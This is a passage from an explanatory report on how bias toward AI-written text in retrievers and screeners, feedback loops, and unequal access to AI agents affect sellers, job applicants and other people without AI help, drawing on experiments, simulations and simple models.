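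Some of the numbers are also based on few cases. After training, the first AugTriever model ranked the human version of a relevant abstract first for 3.0 percent of 300 queries and the AI version first for 6.7 percent (about 9 and 20 queries). Both figures were above 20 percent before training, so this training badly damaged the retriever.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test with retrievers that worked better. They trained three retrievers on MS MARCO. AI text had the larger share of exposure in 16 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset before training, and in 38 after. Eight combinations moved toward human text, and all eight had favored AI text before training.

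Retrievers may favor AI-written text because of the examples they are trained on. A retriever learns by comparing passages that people marked as relevant to a query with other passages. The relevant passages tend to be more polished, with lower perplexity and slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate polish with relevance will also favor AI text.

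The training method explains why the retriever picks this up. Its ideal score for a passage is, up to a constant for each query, the logarithm of the ratio of how common such passages are among the positives to how common they are among the negatives. Suppose that 60 percent of positives and 50 percent of negatives are polished, whatever their topic. Polish then raises a passage's ideal score by ln(0.6/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.41 points, even when it has no bearing on the query.

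Huang and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of retriever with different negatives. When the negatives were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, and so were as polished as the positives, AI text got only 2.3 points more exposure than human text. The gap was 9.7 points with the standard mix, which adds passages that are similar to the query but not marked as relevant, and 10.9 points when the retriever trained only on those similar passages. When the researchers instead chose similar passages from among those relevant to other queries, the gap was again 2.3 points. The polish of the negatives therefore seems to matter more than their similarity to the query.

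Length explains only part of retrievers' preference for AI-written text. The AI versions in Cocktail are mostly shorter than the originals, and retrievers can favor short passages. When Huang and colleagues used longer AI versions, the bias shrank but mostly remained.

Training data is the best-supported explanation for the bias, because changing only the training examples changes it. Architecture alone cannot explain why the same network favors human text before training and AI text after it. Predictability probably plays a part, as one of several surface features that a retriever learns to favor from relevance labels. Huang and colleagues call these labels a plausible contributor but not the sole cause.

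Findings conflict on retrievers trained only on Wikipedia questions. Xion and Nejdl found that this training made all four of their retrievers favor human text on the Wikipedia dataset, whereas Huang and colleagues found that another retriever trained this way favored AI text on all 14 of their datasets. The difference might come from the choice of negative examples in training, but neither paper establishes this.

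If training data is the main cause, competing search systems could easily share the bias. Xion and Nejdl call training on MS MARCO the de facto standard for achieving top results. An unassisted seller whom one system ranks low might therefore do no better on another.

### From clicks to the next ranking

Operators can also train a ranking system on its users' clicks, which creates a feedback loop. The ranking determines what people see, which affects what they click, and those clicks become the labels for the next version.

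Suppose there are as many AI texts as human texts, they are equally good, and the first ranking gives AI text 55 percent of the exposure. If people click in proportion to exposure, AI text gets 55 percent of the clicks, so in the next round of training it makes up 55 percent of the positives but only 50 percent of the available texts. By the formula above, AI text now has an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. The system learned this advantage from its own earlier ranking, since readers had no preference.

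Whether the gap grows depends on the carryover (*c* in the formula for reinforcing disadvantage), which here means how much exposure those 0.2 points bring. The matched-passage tests do not measure the carryover. Operators can weaken the loop by correcting for the extra clicks that texts get from ranking high, or by using human judgments instead of clicks.

Huang and colleagues warn that biased retrieval could amplify AI text. They cite two simulations of such loops, one by Chen and colleagues (2024) on question answering and one by Zhou and colleagues (2025) on recommender systems. The results of such simulations depend on their assumptions about how people click and how often the system retrains.

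Experiments show directly that training a retriever on AI text can make it favor AI text, which is one step of the loop. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it put the human version first for 41.7 percent of queries and the AI version first for 14.6 percent. When they trained it on AI versions of the same passages, it put the human version first for 22.1 percent and the AI version first for 36.7 percent. Seven of their eight retrievers trained on AI text favored AI text. If AI text becomes more common on the web, and operators train on whatever they find there, the bias could grow even without feedback from clicks.

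### What the laboratory leaves out

These studies used public datasets and published retrievers, and none tested a live search engine. Live engines also use other signals, such as links and how recent a page is, which could outweigh a small difference in wording or add to it.

The test also differs from real search because it pairs every human passage with an AI-written version that has the same meaning, so a tiny difference in score often decides which comes first. On the real web, two pages on the same topic usually differ in content too, and those differences may matter more than style. The bias probably matters most where many texts are nearly equivalent, as with product listings or application letters for the same job.

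The tests also use AI versions of good human texts, so they provide little evidence about pages that an AI wrote from scratch, which may contain invented facts. So far, the choice of writing model does not seem to matter much. When Huang and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 rewrites with text by Qwen3-32B, a newer model, five retrievers still favored the AI versions in nearly every case.

### Corrections and their costs

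An operator can correct the bias while training a retriever or afterward. Dai and colleagues added an adjustable penalty during training for cases that show the bias. Training with polished negatives, as Huang and colleagues did, may be another approach, but it made their retriever less accurate. Its ranking quality was 0.475 on a standard scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.493 for the standard mix.

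Wang and colleagues correct the scores of an existing retriever instead. From 128 training examples, they estimate how much perplexity affects the score, and then subtract that effect:

corrected score = original score − *β* × perplexity

Since *β* is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of less predictable texts. It usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale, though BERT lost nearly 8 on COVID-19 research. It also often overshot: ANCE went from −21 to +35 on general web queries, and RoBERTa went from −31 to +32 on scientific papers. These figures use the same scale as the table of retrievers before and after training, but count the first three results instead of only the first. A seller using AI could get around the correction by asking for less predictable prose, while a person who naturally writes plain, predictable sentences would lose out.

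Huang and colleagues average the vector differences between 1,100 human passages and their AI versions, then delete the part of every document's vector that lies along that average. Across 14 datasets, this left between 13 and 68 percent of the original bias, depending on the retriever. On the five datasets where they compared it with the perplexity correction, their method left 51 percent on average and the perplexity correction left 65 percent. They do not report how much their method reduces accuracy. It treats AI style as a single direction, but they found passages that an AI rewrite had moved the opposite way, so it cannot correct every text equally well.

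## Repeated purchasing and competition for limited places

Past orders can influence new ones, much as clicks influence rankings. Firms that buy the same thing every week tend to return to suppliers who have delivered before, and an AI agent that buys for them may do the same. If the agent slightly prefers AI-run sellers, whether that preference stays slight depends largely on how the agent uses its record of past orders.

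### A slight preference and a growing record

Suppose a café chain's purchasing agent sends each batch of broken chairs either to the furniture restorer or to a rival who uses an AI agent to handle his sales. Their work is equally good, but the purchasing agent gives the rival a weight of 1.1 and the restorer a weight of 1. If it chooses separately for each batch, the rival gets 1.1/2.1 of the work, or about 52 percent, however long the arrangement lasts.

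Now suppose the agent also multiplies each weight by the number of batches that seller has already handled. Let *A* be the rival's total so far and *H* the restorer's. The chance that he gets the next batch is

1.1*A* / (1.1*A* + *H*)

On average, his total grows by 1.1 percent for every 1 percent that hers grows. If they start with equal records, and *A* and *H* count multiples of that starting record, then

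*A* = *H*^1.1

His lead, *A*/*H*, is therefore *H*^0.1, so it rises by about 7 percent each time her total doubles. The table also includes a weight of 1.5, which corresponds to choosing the AI option in 60 percent of pairs.

| Growth in total orders | Rival's share, weight 1.1 | Rival's share, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 55% | 71% |
| 100 times | 61% | 85% |
| 1,000 times | 66% | 92% |

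With the smaller preference, a weight of 1.1, the rival's share would not reach 90 percent until total orders had grown to about 17 billion times their starting number. If the restorer began with twice the rival's record, he would catch up only after her own orders had grown about a thousandfold.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot when the records are short. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, if two equally good rivals' chances of winning the next order are proportional to their past sales, luck determines their lasting shares. If each starts with a single order, every final split is equally likely, so early luck could easily outweigh a weight of 1.1. When past sales count more than proportionally, one rival eventually takes the whole market. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) extends this to sellers who differ in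 attractiveness and finds that attractiveness affects which of them becomes the monopolist.

A short memory speeds up the drift because old orders don't dilute recent ones. If the agent looks only at last month's orders, the rival's odds multiply by 1.1 every month, and he gets 76 percent of the work in the twelfth month and 91 percent in the twenty-fourth. If the agent instead counted every order since the start, beginning with one month's record, he would get about 57 percent in the twelfth month. In the formula for reinforcing disadvantage, the short-memory case has a carryover *c* of 1 when the gap is measured as the logarithm of the odds.

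The drift is smaller if the agent sometimes ignores records and weights and picks a supplier at random. If it does this for one order in ten, the rival's share levels off at about 68 percent. With one order in five, it levels off at 59 percent. These random picks matter most to new sellers, since a seller with no past orders would otherwise have a weight of zero forever. More simply, the café chain could cap each supplier at 55 percent of its orders, which would stop the drift at that share.

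### What happened in a simulated freight market

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated repeated purchasing with real language models. Fifty agents each had a load to ship every day for thirty days and chose among twenty carriers. Each agent ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first one with room left. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity and collected customer ratings as they delivered.

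On the first day, before any agent had dealt with the carriers, the three most popular received 79 percent of first choices on average. By the end of the month, the three largest carriers' share had fallen to 42 percent, still above the 18 percent that random choice would have given. If past success simply led to more success, the share should not have fallen. Carriers without ratings also got work. A carrier that started with a displayed rating of 0.25 from four reviews, although its true reliability was 0.90, carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

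Capacity limits caused most of this correction. Full carriers turned loads away, which then went to carriers the agents would otherwise have ignored. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the early favorite took longer to decline but ended with much the same share. The correction raised the average price buyers paid from 0.53 to 0.96. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked better, cutting the final concentration by about a third and doubling the buyers' surplus. Mixing models from three companies had no clear effect, although with five runs per condition the experiment could have missed a modest one.

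The simulated carriers were not divided into human-run and AI-run businesses, and the agents saw prices and scores instead of prose. So the experiment shows how a market can undo a shared preference for certain carriers, but does not measure a preference for AI. In some runs, the agents also kept choosing the same group of carriers all month. The restorer could benefit from the same kind of overflow, because her rival can repair only a limited number of chairs. A human translator competing with an AI service could not count on overflow, since the service may never reach capacity.

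The weight of 1.1 may not last either. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI buyers concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. An update could reverse the drift by raising the restorer's weight above her rival's, or it could lower her weight further.

### Buyers without an assistant

Sellers who serve both assisted and unassisted customers might recover from the unassisted what they lose on the assisted. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market where language models played the renters, assistants and six sellers. The sellers advertised a daily rate below their costs and made up the difference with a refueling charge and an add-on that renters had to cancel in time. An assistant could cancel the add-on but could not refuel the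 car.

Economic theory predicts that this will hurt people without assistants, because sellers raise the daily rate for everyone as assisted customers avoid the add-on, and unassisted customers pay both the higher rate and the fee. In a version of the market with fixed behavioral rules, the extra cost was $3.60 a day. In the version run by language models, over thirty simulated markets, renters who never had an assistant paid $0.40 more, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to +$1.30. Sellers raised the daily rate by about $4.40, but they also cut the fees for everyone. The share of rentals on which unassisted renters paid for the add-on fell by 30 percentage points.

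Assisted renters still saved $8.70 a day, so the gap between the two groups widened even though unassisted renters were hardly worse off than before. Across seven versions of the market, the effect on unassisted renters ranged from a cost to a saving, depending on how much sellers earned from fees when assistants arrived. The simulated renters were also unusual in reading the fine print on 82.5 percent of days, whereas in field tracking at most 1 percent of shoppers open a license agreement.

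### Separate trading networks

Laurito and colleagues worried that AI agents would form networks that humans cannot easily enter, but networks can also split because people who keep getting a bad deal stop dealing with those who offer it. *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science* (Rubin and O'Connor, 2018) models academics who choose whom to work with. Two partners share 10 units of credit. Partners from the same group get 5 each, but when a majority member works with a minority member, the split is 6 to 4 in the majority member's favor.

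Each person can keep only a limited number of partners. Anyone can drop a partner, but both people must agree to a new partnership. At first people accept almost any partner, since some credit is better than none. Once minority members have as many partners as they can keep, they replace partners who leave them 4 units with partners who leave them 5. Majority members would rather keep the old partnerships, but they can't, so they partner with one another. As long as the minority was large enough to supply all the partners its members wanted, at least 95 percent of partnerships ended up within groups.

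In the model, if most people have AI agents and get the better end of each bargain, the unassisted minority might withdraw and trade among themselves, which would give them about 5 units each. Whether they do depends on how much a mixed partnership produces. If it produces 12 units, their 40 percent share is 4.8, and they leave. If it produces 14, they get 5.6 and stay. With a 30 percent share, it would have to produce about 17 for them to stay.

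Members of the favored group may also refuse to work with the other group. In one of Rubin and O'Connor's examples, two members of the favored group produce 18 units together, a mixed pair produces 13, and two members of the other group produce 10. A favored person gets 9 units by working with their own group but only 7.8 in a mixed pair, even with the larger share. This is closest to the closed-agent scenario, in which two AI agents might make a deal so much more cheaply than an agent and a person can that the person has nothing to offer.

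The groups separated only partially when people could change how they bargained as well as whom they worked with. Unequal partnerships tended to end, while fair ones survived. The model assumes that people can tell which group a partner belongs to and bargain accordingly, which may not hold when an AI writes letters under a person's name. Subsidizing mixed partnerships would bring the minority back, but on the same 40 percent terms they had left.

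### First come, first served

Unassisted people can lose places that go to whoever claims them first, even when no bargaining or judgment is involved. Suppose a craft fair is full, and its website offers each canceled stall to the first person who claims it. The restorer checks the site once an hour, and a rival's agent checks every ten seconds. The agent notices a free stall after five seconds on average, so the restorer's chance of checking first is 5/3,600, or 1 in 720. With twenty agents checking at unrelated times, her chance falls to about 1 in 7,500. If she needs two minutes to fill in the form, and the site does not hold the stall for her, an agent will claim it before she finishes.

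Besides applying faster, an agent can send many applications where she sends one. The fair's organizers might also use an AI judge that prefers AI-written applications. The table shows her chance of getting a place against one equally good rival under different rules.

| How the fair allots the stall | Restorer's chance |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.14% |
| First come, first served, one booking per verified person | 0.14% |
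| Random draw at the end of the day, with 50 entries from the rival's agent | 2% |
| Random draw at the end of the day, one entry per verified person | 50% |
| AI judge that gives AI writing a weight of 1.5, one entry each | 40% |

The fair needs both a limit of one booking per person, to remove the advantage of volume, and a random draw, to remove the advantage of speed. Neither rule would help if an AI judge picked the winner, in which case the remedy is to correct or replace the judge. An auction would also remove the advantage of speed, but it would give an advantage to people with more money or bidding skill. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that more capable agents may bid more effectively, a problem that also arises when agents of unequal strength negotiate.

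Websites have mostly responded by trying to keep automated visitors out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a succession of defenses: files that ask programs to stay away, checks for inhuman request rates, puzzles for telling people from programs, contract terms and lawsuits. Developers soon found ways around the technical defenses, and agents that control an ordinary browser are hard to distinguish from their users. Legal limits on automated access predate AI agents. In 2000 a court stopped an auction aggregator whose program generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 directly targets bulk ticket buying by prohibiting circumvention of the controls that enforce sellers' purchase limits.

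Pattison and colleagues argue against blanket bans, because a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead. They accept restrictions that address concrete harms such as fraud and server load. Some platforms told them that an agent answering a single query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. They also want agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, which would let the fair enforce one entry per person without excluding agents. But where people may browse anonymously, they would let an agent prove only that someone has authorized it. The fair would also need to know whether two agents work for the same person.

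People can miss a place without losing it to a faster rival. In Huang and Xiao's tests, unassisted renters ended about one day in six without a car, often because they used up their free hours before finishing a booking. This never happened to renters with an assistant. A simpler form or a reminder might help people who run out of time this way more than any limit on agents.

### Sharing a road with agents

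In the craft-fair example, agents gain by being faster than people, but agents that all make the same choice can leave room for people. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of twenty chose between two identical roads for forty rounds. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of travelers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each round, every player learned which road had been less crowded the round before and was warned that many others might now switch to it.

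All-human groups averaged about 62 minutes. Groups made up only of GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged about 96 because nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, usually explaining that they expected others to switch. The researchers then mixed 240 people and 240 agents in 24 groups.

| Agents among the 20 players | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
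| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

With fifteen agents, people took the less crowded road 91 percent of the time. They seem to have learned to do this from their own trips, since they badly misjudged how many players were agents. Anyone who sent an agent instead would have done worse than the people who chose for themselves.

The size of this advantage depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 to 5 minutes to the average trip in groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash agents, and GPT-5.4 mini did much better when the researchers turned on its reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its default setting even without the warning. The order of recruitment was also linked to how many agents a group had, so the comparison between mixed groups is less reliable than a fully randomized one.

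*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a related failure. People can benefit from such mistakes only when the agents leave something unused. If every agent avoids a second road, people can still use it, but a single canceled stall is gone once one agent claims it.

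## Why people come under pressure to let AI act for them

On the simulated roads, people who chose for themselves did better than anyone who sent an agent. Job applicants often face the opposite incentive. If an employer's model favors AI-written letters, even applicants who would rather write their own do better by using AI, no matter what other applicants do.

### Ten applicants for one post

Suppose ten equally good furniture restorers apply for one commission. A model picks the winner by Luce's choice rule, giving each AI-written application a weight of 1.5 and each human-written one a weight of 1. Each restorer's chance of winning then depends on how many of the other nine use AI.

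| Others using AI | Her chance writing alone | Her chance using AI | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 8.7% | 12.5% | 3.8 points |
| 6 | 7.7% | 11.1% | 3.4 points |
| 9 | 6.9% | 10.0% | 3.1 points |

Switching helps her in every row. If she is the first to adopt, she gains at the expense of the other nine. If she is the last, she only recovers the 10 percent chance she started with. Say the commission is worth $1,000 and AI help costs $30 per application. Adopting raises the first adopter's expected winnings by $43 and the last adopter's by $31. Both gains exceed the fee, so all ten adopt. Together they spend $300 and end up with the same chances as before.

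The gain from switching to AI shrinks as others adopt it, so this arms race has no tipping point. If AI help costs $35, adoption stops at six of the ten people, because a seventh would gain only $34 on average. The six each have an 11.5 percent chance of winning, and the four holdouts each have a 7.7 percent chance.

### When delegation feeds on itself

For delegation to snowball, the gain from it has to grow as more people delegate. This could happen if an operator updates a screening model on recent applications. As more of those applications are AI-assisted, the weight of 1.5 may rise. In the pool of ten, a weight of about 1.83 would make the last adopter's gain as large as the first adopter's was at 1.5. At a weight of 4, the only applicant not using AI has a 2.7 percent chance, and switching would add 7.3 percentage points.

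Retuning could also weaken a model's bias toward AI text. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers mostly favored AI text after training on it, but a screening model trained on how well past hires did their jobs might learn to ignore polished letters if polish no longer predicted good work.

The gain from switching to AI also grows if institutions close the routes that unassisted people use. Suppose an applicant who writes her own letter can telephone the curator, which adds 3 points to her chance, and that AI agents cannot make such calls. The first applicant to switch loses the benefit of the call, so she gains only 1.3 points. If the museum stops answering the telephone once most applicants use AI, the last to switch gains the full 3.1. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Inequality* that citizens without agents could similarly be at a disadvantage if public services start to operate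 as if everyone has one.

How far delegation spreads depends on the strength of this feedback. Suppose people's costs of delegating range evenly from 0 to 100, counting money, effort and any dislike of letting a machine speak for them. Let *s* be the share of people who delegate, and let the benefit of delegating be 10 + *ks*, where *k* is the strength of the feedback. Everyone whose cost is below the benefit delegates, so the share settles where

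*s* = (10 + *ks*) / 100, or *s* = 10 / (100 − *k*)

With *k* at 50, a tenth of people delegate at first. Their delegating raises the benefit to 15, so a few more people delegate, and the share levels off at 20 percent. With *k* at 80, it levels off at half. With *k* at 90 or above, everyone eventually delegates, which takes 14 rounds when *k* is 95.

Everyone can end up delegating to AI without being better off. In this model, the benefit of delegating is how much better a person does by delegating than by holding out at the time of the decision, so it includes avoiding losses that other people's delegation has caused. The most reluctant person gives up nearly 100 to avoid losing 105.

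In a slightly different version, evaluators dislike AI prose while it is rare, so the first people to delegate lose by it. The benefit might then be −10 + 130*s*. Delegation dies out if less than a third of people delegate at the start and spreads to everyone if more do. A short period of free access could push a market past that threshold.

All these numbers are illustrative. To estimate *k*, researchers would have to compare the gain from delegating where few people delegate with the gain where many do.

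### Writing help and the value of a letter

The clearest evidence that writing help can improve people's job prospects predates the current generation of AI. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a field experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in June and July 2021. A randomly chosen half got a tool that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles. They were 8 percent more likely to be hired (confidence interval 3 to 13 percent), though they did not send more applications. The employers who hired them were just as satisfied, rating them 8.84 out of 10 compared with 8.835 for the others. The researchers concluded that clearer writing had helped employers judge ability.

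The experiment could not measure whether other applicants lost the jobs that the assisted ones gained. The researchers expected this effect to be small because the newcomers were competing with established workers. Only half of the newcomers over about five weeks got the tool, so the result is closer to the gain for the first person to adopt it than for the last.

Two years later, in April 2023, a similar market, Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short remote jobs, gave paying members on its higher plans a generative AI button that writes a cover letter from the job description. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids from the months before and after. They found that using the tool raised tailoring, meaning how closely a letter's wording matched the job post, by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to the tool also seemed to raise callbacks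 by about 5 percent, but that result did not hold up in their robustness checks.

Employers could not see which applicants had used the tool, and they soon paid less attention to tailoring. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent after the launch. It fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it, though some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT. Even so, a person who still tailored each letter to the job by hand probably got about a third less credit for doing so.

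An unassisted applicant can therefore lose ground even if employers don't favor AI-written letters. Employers in this market gave less weight to all good letters because they had become easy to produce. They gave 22 percent more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to call back, which favors established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or in wages, so the main effect was probably on who got the work.

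Human employers rewarded tailored letters less as AI letters spread, so *k* in the tipping model was probably negative in this market. An AI screener might not adjust in the same way unless its operator changed it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same platform from 2021 to 2024 and had an LLM grade how well each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a grade one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less. By 2024, it helped as much as bidding about $15 less. Higher grades had also predicted which hired workers would finish with a five-star rating, but this link disappeared. The likely reason is that a good proposal used to take effort. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more time got slightly lower grades.

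They then estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. This is an extreme case, since proposals kept some of their influence in the real market. But it identifies a group that using AI can't protect. Able people who used to stand out by writing careful proposals gain little from AI-written ones, because everyone else can have those too.

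The difference from the 2021 experiment may come from the kind of help applicants received. A grammar tool corrects what they have written about themselves, while a text generator also produces the evidence of interest and effort that employers were looking for.

### More applications per job

Applicants can also compete by sending more applications. Suppose 1,000 people each send 10 applications, spread evenly across 100 employers with one job each. Every employer gets 100 applications, and each person can expect 0.1 offers. If everyone except the restorer uses an agent to send 25, employers get about 250 each and the agent users can still expect about 0.1 offers. The restorer, who still writes 10 by hand, can expect only about 0.04, even though the employers have no preference among applications.

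In Galdin and Silbert's sample of Freelancer.com records, applications per job rose from 28.9 before ChatGPT to 62.7 afterward, while the share of jobs filled hardly changed. The chance that a given application would win fell to 45 percent of its earlier level, almost exactly what the extra applications alone would produce. But AI may not be the only reason for the increase. Cui and colleagues saw no large rise in applications in the months around the tool's launch, and they suggest that the platform's limits on monthly bids may have prevented one.

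Figures from 2026 show heavy competition in ordinary hiring too. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites data from the recruiting firm Ashby, whose customers process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the United States through August and reports 194 applications per hire. Of every 1,000 applications, 32 led to a first interview and 5 to a job. Ashby and Greenhouse sell hiring software to different customers, so the gap between 291 and 194 probably means little.

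Part of the rise in applications per job predates AI writing tools. Britain's Institute of Student Employers counted 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3 and more than twice as many by 2022/3. The average has since reached 140, according to *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026). Fewer vacancies also play a part. *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports an 8 percent fall in graduate recruitment over one year. In the United States, *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) finds that applications per hire tripled between 2021 and 2024, a period that starts well before ChatGPT's release.

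AI makes it very cheap to apply for jobs in bulk. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, describes tools costing about $20 that apply to every job on Greenhouse's platform. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told her that recruiters respond with AI filters, and that candidates who keep getting rejected then apply to even more jobs. He calls this an "AI doom loop". Most recruiters plan to use more AI in 2026, including for prescreening, according to Fortune (2026).

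High application volumes give employers a reason to screen applications with a model before a person reads them. The restorer may then face a model that prefers AI writing, even at a museum where staff once read every letter. About 63 percent of applicants in the United States have already had an interview with an AI system, according to Axios, and only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't screening out qualified people. If the extra applications lead employers to rely on AI screening, and AI screening rewards AI writing, *k* could be positive after all. Xu and colleagues suggest that the résumé styles dominant models favor could become entrenched over repeated hiring cycles, though they did not test this.

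### Dependence

People who have delegated for a while may find it hard to stop. In the tipping model, suppose the feedback weakens from 95 to 50 after everyone has delegated, perhaps because employers correct their screening models. If people could go back freely, the share who delegate would fall to 20 percent. If habit and lost practice added a 15-point penalty for going back, the share would fall only to 50 percent. Correcting the preference for AI would then leave many people paying for help they would never have bought without that preference.

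Sharp and colleagues expect that people with fewer alternatives will probably rely on agents more, and so will suffer more when an agent makes mistakes or the service goes down. They also think dependence is avoidable if agents explain their reasoning and build users' own competence.

Cui and colleagues' data on editing give some support to the claim about unevenness. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. Among workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored than the median, 68 percent spent less than a minute editing on average, compared with 51 percent of the others. The weaker writers, who had the most to learn from practice, were handing over more of the task. But the study doesn't measure whether anyone's own writing got worse, and a worker who saves time on letters may spend it on coding.

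Many people also resisted the tool. About 47 percent of the workers with access to it used it for fewer than a tenth of their bids, while 26 percent used it for more than nine-tenths. The tool cost members nothing extra, so price can't explain this split. People evidently differ a lot in how willing they are to delegate or how useful they find the tool.

### What pushes back

Some human readers mark down text they recognize as AI-written. The larger discount on letters from the Freelancer.com tool suggests employers there could spot some of them. If a model gives AI prose a weight of 1.5 and a curator who reads the shortlist gives it 0.8, the combined weight is roughly 1.2. The curator's weight would have to be about 0.67 to cancel the model's preference. Cui and colleagues note that detection tools are unreliable, so some people who wrote every word themselves would also be penalized.

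A practical test in front of the curator is harder to delegate to AI. But a museum with 250 applicants may have time to test only 20, and if a model chooses the 20, its preference for AI-assisted applications will again affect who gets tested. Drawing the 20 at random from the applicants who meet the basic requirements would avoid this.

Limits on applications deal with volume more directly. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a cap of 10 applications each would bring the restorer's expected offers back to 0.1. Freelancer.com limits free members to 6 bids a month but sells larger allowances, up to 100 bids on a plan that costs $8.95 a month.

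Greenhouse lets each job seeker flag one job a month as their top choice, so an agent that applies to a thousand jobs still has only one flag to use for its user. Chait told Royle that employers hire applicants who flag their job at about five times the usual rate. Some of that difference must come from people flagging the jobs that suit them best, so the effect of the flag itself is probably smaller. Greenhouse has also bought a company whose AI interviews every applicant, on the theory that nobody will send thousands of applications if each requires an interview. But 38 percent of applicants say they have walked away from a job because of an AI interview, according to Axios, so the interviews may drive off some of the people who least want to deal with AI.

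Other employers stop taking applications. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes a hiring manager at a startup in India that turned off its LinkedIn postings because of low-quality applications and ones that AI had tailored to the listing. He still searches LinkedIn for candidates himself. Closing applications removes the advantage of mass applying, but it also shuts out a restorer with no contacts and a thin online profile, however well she writes.

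## Who can get a capable AI agent

When ten equally good restorers can all buy the same AI help for $30, the arms race costs each one money but leaves their chances equal. Their chances become unequal if some can't buy the help or can get only a weaker version. Sharp and colleagues sort these differences into three dimensions: the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

### Availability, quality and quantity

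To get a capable AI agent, a person must live where one is offered, which depends on sellers, regulators and infrastructure. They must also be able to use it, which depends on price, digital skills, language support and ease of use. An agent needs software that lets its model plan and operate other programs, so access to a chatbot is not enough. Only a few providers supply good versions of this software. Some people choose not to use agents for ethical or practical reasons, so differences in use don't always reflect barriers.

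Websites may turn away even a good agent. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experiment with agents on the site. They also see a legal standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from both its user and the platform. Under that standard, the furniture restorer's agent could list her chairs only on marketplaces that allow it.

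An agent's quality depends on the intelligence of its underlying model and on the agent's speed, reliability, ability to use other software, and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. These qualities may not all improve together. Intelligent models could become cheap while a few platforms still control the databases and services that an agent needs.

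Having more agents is a separate advantage because they can try different approaches at once. If one agent has a 20 percent chance of finding the best supplier, ten agents that search independently have an 89 percent chance, but ten copies that all search in the same way still have only a 20 percent chance. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which extra agents help much less when they are very alike.

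They argue that agents differ from earlier tools in two ways. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool, and agents can compete directly with one another. A better word processor improves the restorer's letters no matter what software her customers use. When she and a customer haggle over a fixed sum, a better agent helps her only if the customer's agent hasn't improved as much.

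Falling prices can only partly equalize access to capable agents. Companies offer cheap basic agents to attract users and charge more for better planning, greater reliability or a wider set of tools. More capable models usually cost more per token (the unit of text for which providers charge), and complex tasks use more tokens. A cheap agent may soon be good enough for a job such as filling in a form. In a negotiation, though, it could improve every year and still lose to a premium agent that improves as fast. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

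Anyone can download some models, but using them still takes computing power and expertise. Governments could also limit access by allowing exports of only weaker versions of their country's agents.

### Unequal agents in negotiation

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of model matters by having nine models negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The five budgets ranged from 80 percent of the wholesale cost to 120 percent of the retail price.

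GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, did badly as both buyer and seller. As sellers, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made about 13 and 12 times its total profit. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed relatively few deals, so it did not earn the most. In a separate test with six sizes of the same model, larger versions got better deals in both roles.

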